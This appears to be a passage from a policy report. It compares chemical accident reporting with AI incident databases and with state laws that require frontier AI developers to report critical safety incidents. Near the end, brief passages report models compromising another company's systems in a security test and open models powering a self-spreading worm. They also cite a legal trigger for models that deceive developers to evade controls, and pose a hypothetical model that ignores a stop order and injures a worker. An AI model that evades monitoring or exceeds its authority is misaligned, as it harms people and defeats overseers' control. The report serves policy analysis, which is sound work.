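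PEER's *Industrial Chemical Accidents Rise Amid Safety Rollbacks* (2026) gives almost the same totals. PEER, an association of environmental civil servants whose lawsuit led to the reporting rule, blames ageing plants and notes that most American refineries were built before 1985. Age may well make failures more likely, but it poorly explains such a fast increase, because a refinery built in 1985 was already 36 years old in 2021 and only 40 in 2025. The EPA's proposal to relax the RMP rule cannot be responsible either, since the agency published it only in 2026.

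The reporting duty began in March 2020, so 2021 was its first full year. The board had expected about 200 reports a year, but J. J. Keller's *Agency publicly posts facility-submitted data on releases* (2022) shows that it received just over 150 in the first 25 months, little more than a third of the expected number.

The board's older list of 1,923 serious releases also suggests that many companies were not reporting. The list averages roughly 183 releases a year, but companies reported only 60 accidents with a death or serious injury for 2021. The rule may not cover some of the listed releases, but serious accidents are unlikely to have suddenly fallen by two-thirds.

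Companies then had several reasons to start reporting. According to CSB's *ARR Supporting Statement A* (2024), the board referred no violations for enforcement in the rule's first year and instead told companies about their duty to report. In September 2022, AIHA (2022), an association of workplace health specialists, publicised the board's new guidance to report if in doubt. In federal fiscal year 2023, which began the next month, reports rose by 51 percent, but those involving serious injuries rose by only 11 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rise in Chemical Accidents Should Augment Safety Board Response*. One would expect this pattern if companies had begun to report more doubtful cases.

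A regulator that starts collecting AI incident reports should expect a similar rise while companies learn the rules, and should not use the first year as a baseline.

Growing compliance is a less convincing explanation for the latest figures. By PEER's count, accidents with deaths or injuries rose from 73 in 2024 to 89 in 2025, when the rule was already five years old. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned* reports that the board received 46 reports in the three months to November, the first time the average had passed 14 a month. The increase from 2024 to 2025 is small enough to be chance, but it could also be the start of a real rise in such accidents.

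The number of fatal accidents would be the best guide to whether accidents are becoming less common, because companies can rarely hide a death. But only 90 of the 586 reports that Safety+Health counted involved a death, or about 16 a year. A number that small can easily change by a third from one year to the next by chance.

The count is also still incomplete. Coyle's *CSB Updates Accidental Release Reporting Data* (2025) found that the December release added 58 accidents, seven of which had happened before the previous release's July cut-off. He also lists accidents from the news that companies apparently should have reported but did not. Scientific American's *Back-to-Back Chemical Accidents Raise Alarm over EPA Push to Reduce Oversight* cites a campaign coalition that found media coverage of 215 chemical incidents in 2025, compared with the board's 133. The coalition does not apply the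 board's reporting trigger, so the difference of 82 does not measure how many reports are missing. Its yearly totals could still help check the trend, because companies do not decide which incidents are included.

The fall in RMP accidents and the rise in CSB reports may both be real. The CSB's rule has no threshold quantity, so it also covers plants that are not on the EPA's RMP register, and accidents could be rising at those plants while falling at registered ones. As PCI points out, the CSB's data do not identify which of the 133 accidents happened at RMP plants. The two agencies could find out by matching their records, which would also reveal some of the reports each is missing.

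## What do near misses and investigations add?

Serious accidents are too rare to reveal a plant's weaknesses in time, so analysts also study near misses, small leaks and overdue repairs. CSB (2018) argued that near misses offer more opportunities to learn because major accidents are "low probability, high consequence" events. Investigators can also learn things from a single disaster that a form can't record, including which warnings managers received and why they didn't act on them.

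### When does a small event warn of a large one?

A small event is a useful warning of a large one only if the two share causes. Clay, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Safety & Process Safety*, give three cases from the files of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

In the first, a worker at a chemical factory apparently climbed through an unlocked hatch onto a roof and fell, fracturing a rib. The accident had no direct lesson for process safety, because the same fall could have happened in any industry.

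In the second, a whisky distillery lost about 2,000 litres of strong alcohol through a broken sight glass, a window for watching the flow. A containment wall held the liquid, a sensor stopped the transfer and nothing caught fire. The event would not have appeared in injury records because nobody was hurt, but it revealed a weak point in the equipment and showed that two safeguards worked.

In the third, two workers breathed in chlorine and one went to hospital briefly. The employer reported two ordinary workplace injuries. Investigators found that pumps and seals had failed, which let chlorine flow backwards through the water pipes and escape from an open tank. The company had analysed the plant's hazards several times without identifying that route. The injuries were fairly minor, but the fault could have caused a much larger release.

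Someone had to read what happened to sort these cases, because severity and type of report were not enough. British employers report about 70,000 non-fatal injuries a year, while the regulator had only about 450 records coded as dangerous leaks over seven years. Because there are so many injury reports to read, Clay and colleagues proposed using software to search them for process safety lessons.

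They also warned that injury reports are a biased sample. These reports over-represent faults that hurt someone nearby, such as opening a pipe that nobody had isolated. Design faults, and faults at sites that usually have no staff, such as gas compressor stations, appear less often. An analyst who relied on injury reports might recommend closer supervision of maintenance and overlook a relief valve that was too small.

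### The four-tier pyramid

After the Texas City explosion, the CSB asked the oil industry and its main union to develop standard measures of process safety. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, published them in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. The measures form a pyramid of four tiers, with the rarest and most serious events at the top. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2016) describes each tier. The examples below are invented and all concern the same fuel tank.

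| Tier | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major process safety incidents | The tank overflows, the fuel ignites and a worker dies |
| 2 | Less severe process safety incidents | A small spill burns a worker, who needs medical treatment but no time off |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | The fuel rises above its safe limit and an automatic shut-off stops the pump |
| 4 | Failures of operating discipline | The test of the automatic shut-off is overdue |

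According to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, Tiers 1 and 2 are suitable for national public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are for a plant's own use. One reason is that each company chooses its own Tier 4 measures. Keim, who described the standard to the CSB for API, gave examples including completing training on schedule, inspecting critical equipment and holding emergency drills. A plant that tests its shut-offs every month could have more overdue tests than one that tests them every five years, and still be safer.

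Safety specialists call measures near the bottom *leading indicators*, because they can reveal a weakness before anything escapes. *Lagging indicators* count events that have already happened. BP watched its injury rate, which is a lagging indicator. Hopkins (2009) argues in *Thinking about process safety* that the rate was the wrong measure because it tracked personal safety, not because it was lagging. The Baker panel itself recommended a lagging indicator based on fires, explosions and hazardous releases. Hopkins's argument is persuasive, since BP would have learned more about the danger of an explosion from a count of small fires than from a perfect record of training workers not to fall.

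The pyramid is based on the assumption that events in the lower tiers come before those in the upper ones. AIChE suggests that if minor events become more frequent, a serious one may be imminent. In *Correlating Process Safety Leading Indicators with Performance*, Forest, a safety manager at the chemical company Celanese, treats this as a claim to test and argues that a true leading indicator should correlate with actual incidents. He compares incidents with near misses, activations of automatic safety systems and openings of pressure relief devices, using a chi-square test to check whether they occur together more often than chance would explain.

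Even a clear result from one company would not show that the pyramid holds elsewhere, partly because near-miss counts depend heavily on workers' willingness to report. Suppose workers report 40 of 50 near misses at one plant and 20 of 100 at another. The second plant has twice as many near misses but half as many reports. If it also has more accidents, an analyst could wrongly conclude that near misses are a sign of safety. Automatic records of shut-offs and valve openings avoid much of this problem, because the equipment can log them without anyone filing a report.

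According to the standard's introduction, reproduced by GlobalSpec, a statistically valid indicator needs a consistent definition, enough data, a way to adjust for the amount of activity, and a fairly stable group of reporters. Tier 1 often lacks enough data. AFPM, the American refiners' trade association, cautions that Tier 1 events are too rare for year-to-year comparisons to show real change.

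### The near misses that the EPA doesn't see

The RMP rule requires companies to investigate any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have done so. But the five-year accident history covers only releases that did harm, according to *EPA RFI*, a summary by the consultancy Primatech of the EPA's 2014 request for comments. A company can therefore investigate a near miss thoroughly and keep the findings in its own files, where people at other plants won't see them.

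EPA inspectors found that some companies hadn't investigated incidents that could have been catastrophic under slightly different circumstances. Other companies skipped the investigation because the accident had destroyed the equipment or they planned to retire it, although similar equipment elsewhere might have had the same fault. Some delayed their investigations indefinitely. The EPA asked whether it should set a deadline for investigations and add near misses to the accident history.

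A reported accident can also include a near miss. In February 2015 an explosion at the ExxonMobil refinery in Torrance, California, threw a piece of equipment weighing about 80,000 pounds onto scaffolding around a vessel of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. The CSB warned that if the debris had broken the vessel, the release could have caused many casualties among workers and neighbours. An RMP filing could describe the explosion accurately without mentioning this near miss, which was the accident's most important lesson.

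British law requires companies to report some near misses, called "dangerous occurrences", which are often defined by a quantity. As Clay and colleagues explain, a company must report a sudden, uncontrolled release of 500 kilograms or more of a flammable liquid or gas in the open air, or 10 kilograms or more of flammable gas inside a building, even if it does no harm. A fixed quantity is easier to apply than a test of whether an event "could reasonably" have become a catastrophe, and the result doesn't depend on chance conditions such as the wind. But it can miss a small leak that reveals a serious design fault, so the two kinds of trigger work best together.

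### From the explosion to the recommendations

The CSB's investigation of Texas City found details that a form can't capture. On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a tower that separated liquids used in making petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid in without letting any out. According to the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the liquid in the 170-foot tower had reached 158 feet by 1:04 p.m., while the control system showed 7.9 feet. A back-up alarm also failed.

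The liquid overflowed into a pipe, and the rising pressure opened three relief valves, which sent the liquid to a drum with a stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

CSB investigators arrived the next morning. They conducted 370 interviews, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, tested instruments and examined data from five years of earlier startups. The final report took two years, but the board made its most urgent recommendations sooner. In August 2005 it told BP to set up the independent panel that James Baker later led. In October it asked API to write rules on where companies could put trailers.

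An RMP filing could have recorded the release, the deaths and the failed equipment. It could also have included a tick for "management error", but a tick would not have told another refinery what the managers had done. The CSB found that:

- Eight serious releases had come from the same stack in earlier years, and neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, had investigated them. The board's interim findings, announced by CSB in October 2005, mentioned four that had formed vapour clouds at ground level without igniting.
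- Most earlier startups had also produced high liquid levels in the tower.
- Amoco had replaced the drum with similar equipment in 1997 instead of connecting it to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour safely. In 2002 BP engineers proposed a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.
- BP had ordered budget cuts of 25 percent in 1999 and again in 2005. The central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight.
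- After a fire at the refinery in 2004, BP's own investigators had concluded that "bad news is not encouraged" and that incentives might lead people to hide mistakes.

Another refinery that read only "operator error" might retrain its operators, but after reading the full account it could also check its level gauges, move its trailers and find out whether anyone had investigated its own small releases.

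The earlier releases are less useful as proof that near misses predict disasters. Investigators started with a disaster and looked backwards, so they were likely to find warnings. Nobody knows how many refineries had just as many unexplained releases but no explosion. The case-control study that Rosenthal and colleagues proposed would help answer this by looking for the same warnings at plants without accidents.

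### What became of the recommendations?

The CSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. By March 2025 it had closed 25 of its 26 Texas City recommendations as successful. Companies and agencies may have been more willing to act on these recommendations than on most, because Texas City was one of the board's most prominent investigations.

The board also sometimes closes a recommendation when the recipient hasn't done exactly what it asked. It issued the recommendation behind the four-tier standard in March 2007 and closed it in October 2022, twelve years after the standard first appeared. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) explains that API had met the technical request, but the drafting committee lacked the regulators, environmental groups and community leaders the board had wanted. The board judged the result an "acceptable alternative".

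The recommendation still open in 2025 asks OSHA to require a safety review before mergers, staff reductions and budget cuts that could affect process safety. It addresses some of the investigation's most important findings, and the board rates OSHA's response unacceptable. New rules about trailers may have been easier to accept because they do not let a safety regulator influence how a company spends its money.

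The board's future is uncertain. King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026) reports that Congress funded it for fiscal 2026, but CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* states that the President proposes to eliminate its funding. According to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*, the board has fewer than 50 employees, and only two of its five seats are filled, too few for a quorum. Both members' terms end in February 2027.

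The Chemical Safety Board is still operating, and in November 2026 it renewed a warning about equipment that lets workers stop a leak from a safe distance (Bureaucracy Times, *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards*, 2026). The board had linked the lack of such equipment to three disasters in 2019, but its recommendations to the EPA and OSHA had been open for more than two years.

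### Why do stored lessons go unused?

Even a good investigation can't help prevent accidents if the people who need it can't find it. In the 1990s, *Learning the Lessons from Past Accidents* (Jefferson, Chung and Kletz) examined how engineers searched accident databases. A search for "sulphuric acid" would find very few cases. A search for "acid" would find many more, but some would have nothing to do with acidity, because the index recorded which chemicals were present but not their role in the accident.

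In one example, a road tanker had carried benzene, a toxic liquid. Workers boiled out the tanker and tested the air before a man went in to remove the remaining sludge. He worked for two hours, took a lunch break, went back in and collapsed within half an hour, because disturbing the sludge had released trapped benzene. Someone about to clean a storage tank that had held a different toxic liquid needs this lesson, but probably wouldn't search for "benzene" or "tanker".

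Jefferson and colleagues built a prototype that stored the relationships between chemicals, equipment and tasks. If it had no exact match for a search, it looked for a related case, such as an accident during unloading when the user had asked about loading. They also planned to deliver lessons without a search. A designer would see relevant accidents in the drawing software, and a maintenance worker would receive them with the permit for the job. This is sensible, because a worker who doesn't know about a hazard has no reason to search for it. But the prototype could return only one case at a time, and the researchers had not yet connected it to the drawing or permit software.

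*History Does Not Have to Repeat Itself* (Mitropetros and Gasche, 2016) describes a database that DECHEMA, a German chemical engineering association, started in 1996. A company emails its internal report of an accident or near miss, in any format. An officer removes the company's name, the place and the year, and a group of experts decides whether the case teaches anything new. The experts then work out what happened, question the company if necessary, and rewrite the report, which can take several years. They often replace a chemical's name with the property that mattered, such as "flammable", so that readers don't dismiss the case because they use a different substance.

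After 20 years DECHEMA's database had just over 140 entries, about seven a year, while the French government's ARIA database had more than 40,000. The small collection is easier to learn from, but it can't show whether an accident keeps recurring, because DECHEMA's experts reject reports that repeat a known lesson. The year and place are also removed from each entry, so researchers can't check whether a plant later fixed the fault. A regulator that wants both lessons and statistics should keep the original reports and publish edited cases separately.

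A 2010 review of the European Commission's eMARS database, cited by Mitropetros and Gasche, found that the quality of reports varied greatly between countries, that few covered near misses and that most analysed underlying causes only superficially. In *Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (2022), Wood, Koutelos and colleagues call it *single-loop learning* when a company simply replaces a broken pipe, and *double-loop learning* when it also questions the decision that let the pipe decay, such as a cut in the maintenance budget. Most of the lessons in accident databases are single-loop, so they are of little help to a plant with different pipes but the same budget problem.

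Wood and colleagues list four major accidents between 2013 and 2020 in which companies had failed to apply lessons that were already public. At West Fertilizer, for example, earlier accidents had shown the danger of contaminated ammonium nitrate. Wood and colleagues mainly blame a "command and control" style of management, which rewards obedience and discourages questions, but the four cases don't show that this was the main reason the companies failed to apply the lessons. Disasters also give a one-sided picture of how well databases work, because an accident that someone prevented after reading an old report leaves no record.

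Chevron's internal investigations had identified a need for corrosion-resistant pipes at its refinery in Richmond, California, but the company did not install them. The CSB found that this contributed to a major fire there in 2012. Better searching would not have been enough, because Chevron already had the finding in its own files. The company needed to give someone a deadline, a budget and the authority to replace the pipes.

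Since 2015, the EU's third Seveso Directive has required companies to review past accidents involving the same substances and processes, and to explain in their safety reports what they have done to prevent similar ones. But the inspectors who check this work may lack the necessary skills. *Learning lessons from accidents* (Weibull, Fredstrom and Wood, 2020), which draws on a workshop for inspectors from 24 countries, reports that some authorities chose inspectors at random, without enough training in how to analyse causes, to report accidents to the European Commission.

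Engineering courses rarely teach how to analyse past accidents. Wood and Allford (2025) wrote the *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* for the Commission to help fill that gap. It explains how to choose a question, select relevant cases, code each case in the same way and look for patterns. It also advises caution with machine learning, which has limitations when a dataset is small and its reports differ widely. An inspector with this training could ask a company which past accidents it had reviewed, judge whether it had chosen the right ones, and check what it had changed at the plant.

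## What do public AI incident databases record?

The main public collections of AI incidents rely on the news. They include an incident because someone wrote about it in public and a reader or a program found it, whereas companies had to file the accidents in RMP*Info. The collections are therefore more like the CSB's old list of 1,923 releases, which staff compiled largely from news coverage, than the EPA's register of plants.

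### The three main collections

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018 so that developers could learn from one another's failures. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which he co-founded, now runs it. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post, and a human editor reviews each submission. The database had 6,173 reports in May 2026, when Daniel Atherton was the only person listed on its editing team (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), so each incident has about four reports on average.

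*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 123 named contributors sent 84 percent of the submissions. Most of those who described their methods submitted articles they happened to read.

The OECD's monitor instead uses software to compile its entries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and write each entry's title, summary and labels. The OECD does not verify the articles. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 entries, some 5,900 more than in late February.

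The OECD also published a common reporting framework in 2025, a standard set of items for describing an incident in any country. The monitor's labels follow it, and the OECD is developing a form for submitting incidents directly. Until that form opens, the monitor applies the framework only to summaries of news stories, not to accounts from people involved.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It now takes submissions from the public, and its reviewers check them against published criteria. The repository had more than 1,000 entries, according to an undated description quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. In its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic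 or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC also invites cases in which secrecy about a system contributed to a public backlash.

| Collection | What counts | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part | Date, description, developer, deployer (whoever used the system), harmed parties, system |
| OECD monitor | An event in which AI led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment; also "hazards" that could plausibly lead to one | Date, country, industry, people affected, type of harm, the AI system's task |
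| AIAAIC repository | A sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | Location, industry, technology, system, type of transparency problem, impact |

The OECD's "hazard" category is much broader than a near miss. Of the nine entries first listed for 2 December 2026, five recorded warnings. In one, Elon Musk said that AI could lead to human extinction, and in another the Greek prime minister warned students about deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings). When Mengesha and colleagues counted, the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so quoting the total as the number of incidents would have overstated that number by more than half.

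### How a court filing becomes an entry

On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case that contained AI-generated legal errors. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, use the case as an example. Under their rules, a news story about it becomes an entry in five steps:

1. A contributor enters the article's address, title, author, publication date and full text, and leaves the incident number blank if the event seems new.
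2. An editor searches existing entries for the firm, the case and the AI system.
3. The editor checks that the source describes a specific event and real harm or near harm, and that the harm probably would not have happened in the same way without AI. If a lawyer had caught the errors in a private draft, the event would not normally have qualified.
4. The editor dates the incident to the day the firm filed the motion, not the day the story appeared.
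5. The editor writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, then labels the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the system.

The result was Incident 1558, "Sullivan & Cromwell Reportedly Filed Emergency Bankruptcy Motion Containing AI-Generated Legal Errors". The title includes "reportedly" because the database collects public allegations without ruling on them. Some lower-numbered entries concern events in mid-June, so if editors number entries in order, this one appeared more than two months after the motion.

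Another law firm would want to know what checks Sullivan & Cromwell had and why they failed. No field is set aside for this information, although an attached article may include it.

### When do several reports make one incident?

If a court later punished the firm, the AIID's editors would attach the news to Incident 1558 rather than create a new entry. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days. It then compares new events with existing entries and can merge them, but the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. One entry for 2 December 2026 concerns Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which the company agreed to in 2025.

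Human editors must decide whether related events count as one incident or several. The AIID has one incident for the more than 8,000 users whom Discord's moderation software reportedly banned wrongly, and two for delivery robots from different companies that hit bus shelters in Chicago two days apart. Both decisions are reasonable, but they make the incident count a poor measure of harm. Editors may also create one entry for a disinformation campaign and another for a notable video within it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes among its unsolved problems whether repeated failures of the same kind should count as one incident or many.

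Editors also have to use judgement when dating incidents. If nobody knows when the harm began, they may use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of the article. A chart of incidents by year therefore partly reflects the dates of lawsuits and articles.

Near misses are the hardest to classify. The AIID counts a near harm if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. By that rule, the automatic shut-off in the chemical pyramid's third tier would not count, although chemical companies track such events as early warnings.

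### What are the collections good for?

A designer can learn from a single well-documented case that a failure is possible. Between May and July 2026, Atherton added 19 entries about errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records. One concerns false quotations that reportedly came from CoCounsel, a legal research tool. A law firm that reads this entry has good reason to check every quotation, including those from specialised products, even if it doesn't know how often such errors occur.

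Researchers also use the cases to build taxonomies. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) developed one from privacy and ethics incidents in the AIAAIC repository, covering types of incident and the factors that contributed to them. The AIID hosts several others, including one that sorts incidents by technical cause and marks each cause as "known" or "potential". This distinction is useful because outsiders often have to guess the cause. However, Sidhu and colleagues report that editors have not applied any taxonomy to the whole database.

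There is little evidence on how consistently people apply these categories. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has a taxonomy for which two people classify each incident independently and others review their work. AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* acknowledges that mistakes still happen. Mengesha and colleagues compared a language model with a panel of people on two questions about which incidents matched a definition. The model differed from the people no more than they differed from one another, but the test was too small to be conclusive.

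### Why can't the counts measure risk?

Self-driving cars provide the best test of coverage, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AIID's entries on self-driving cars from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

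The researchers also used each series to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with the 9.7 percent expected by chance. That is a score of 0.06 on a standard scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the mismatch probably comes from scope, since the AIID entries included Teslas under human supervision and some cars outside California. Even so, someone who had only the AIID could not have worked out when collisions were rising in California.

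The gap is far larger for chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AIID and 77 in the OECD monitor. After they removed duplicates and general articles, the OECD's 77 entries came down to three individual cases. They estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place that year. This estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the databases would contain almost none of these conversations.

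An incident reaches a database only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI contributed to it, keeps a record and tells a journalist or another reporter, and a contributor or program then finds the story. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these five steps, about 3 percent would reach the database. Mengesha and colleagues expect the recorded incidents to be mostly sudden, dramatic events with English-speaking victims. A credit-scoring model that slowly disadvantages poor, non-English-speaking neighbourhoods is much less likely to appear.

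Trends are unreliable for similar reasons. The AIID added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton, and 148 between May and July, a rise of 37 percent. But at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton searched its local news for older cases. Without those 15, the rise is 23 percent. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

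Journalists have used material from the AI Incident Database (AIID) to support general claims about AI harm. In TIME, Booth (2026) cited a 50 percent yearly rise in AIID reports as evidence that AI's potential for harm had become clearer. Abraham and colleagues report that an AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and that four days later the Guardian presented the claim in a headline as a study's finding.

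The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using the share adjusts for growing attention to AI, but not for how much people use it. If newspapers published twice as many articles about AI companies' stock prices, the share would fall even if no system became safer.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Of the eleven AIID entries numbered 1537 to 1547, five concern robotaxis run by Waymo and two concern robotaxis run by its competitor Zoox. Waymo has a much larger fleet, so these numbers don't show that its cars are more dangerous. Most kinds of AI have no public register of systems in use that would allow a fair comparison.

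The public also sees little of what happens inside AI companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security test without adequate safeguards, and its models compromised another AI company's systems. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A database built from news reports could not have included those incidents earlier.

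### Who else should report?

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that without a shared record of failures, every product team starts with no knowledge of earlier ones. He had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but eight years later few do. A company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone may have to give it to the victim's lawyers. An open collection can continue without companies' cooperation because it uses information that is already public.

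That is a good argument for keeping such a collection, but McGregor goes too far when he calls the AIID "the world's standard measure of AI harms". He also co-wrote the self-driving car study, which found that its counts were a poor measure.

CSET recommended in 2024 that governments accept incident reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups as well as from companies. It also warned against relying on voluntary reports alone, because voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Laws now require some developers to report the most serious incidents, but they do not cover many lesser harms.

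Matias and Zhang make a stronger case for independent reports about open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Developers of these models usually can't see how people use them, whereas the developer of a hosted chatbot can search its logs after an accident. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that open models could power a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) that could change its strategy as it spread. Many AI agents also run where the model's developer cannot observe them. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from everyone in the chain between developer and user, and a system that makes reporting easy.

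People notice failures that automatic monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. But the victim of an AI-powered worm may see only a locked computer and not know that a model was involved. A public reporting form would record few of these attacks unless the security specialists who examine the computers also used it.

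## What must AI developers report by law?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain serious incidents to a government. As of December 2026, only the Californian and European duties are in force. New York's and Illinois's begin on 1 January 2027. The United States has no general federal reporting duty, although the White House has demanded reports.

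So far these laws have done little to inform the public about incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, found that the public had learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, government evaluators and companies whose systems AI agents had breached. One reason is that the American laws set a very high threshold for reporting.

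### Three state laws

California came first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CalMatters (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had agreed changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the act with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

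The table draws on SB 53, on the New York bill that rewrote the RAISE Act (New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)), on the reporting section now in New York law (New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026)) and on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California |
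| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition | Same definition |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one has occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
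| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Exempt; yearly summary from 2028 | Exempt; yearly summary by January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Reporting begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

An operation is a single arithmetic step, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The figure works like a chemical threshold quantity, but it is harder to check because often only the developer knows how much computing a model took. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers.

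Training computation is also a poor measure of danger. Some chemical companies avoided the RMP rule by cutting their chemical stocks, which made their plants safer. A developer that finds a way to train an equally capable model with less computation may fall below the threshold, but its model is no less dangerous. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but don't require it.

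In all three states, every frontier developer must report, but only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can be penalized for not reporting. A smaller company that trained a model above the threshold would break the law by not reporting, but would face no fine under it. For a company with just over $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

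Businesses that use the models have no duty to report under these laws. If a bank runs an agent built on a frontier model and the agent causes harm, the duty to report falls on the model's developer, which may never learn of the harm. Matias and Zhang note that hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments.

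### What is a critical safety incident?

In all three laws, any of these events is a critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
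- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

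Suppose a frontier model running the machinery in a chip factory keeps going after an operator tells it to stop, and injures one worker. The developer would probably have to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury. If the same failure destroyed $900 million of equipment in an empty building, the developer would probably not have to report it, because the damage would fall below the $1 billion threshold. The CSB requires chemical companies to report releases that do at least $1 million of damage.

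The laws also leave out harm from a model that is still under control. If a chatbot encourages a user's suicidal thoughts and the user dies, the developer still controls the model, nobody has stolen its weights, and the death toll is far below 50. The developer could know about the death and not have to report it to any of the three states.

None of the laws defines "loss of control". Managers in the chemical industry who had to interpret "significant" damage for themselves used very different limits, and AI developers could easily do the same. One developer might apply the term only to a model that resists being switched off, while another might apply it to any agent that acts outside its instructions. Because an incident must also involve an injury to be reportable under this term, the difference will matter only in a few serious cases.

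Only the deception trigger can apply before any harm has occurred, so it is the closest these laws come to requiring reports of near misses. But it does not cover a model that openly ignores a restriction, and the developer decides whether a deception "materially" increased the chance of a catastrophe.

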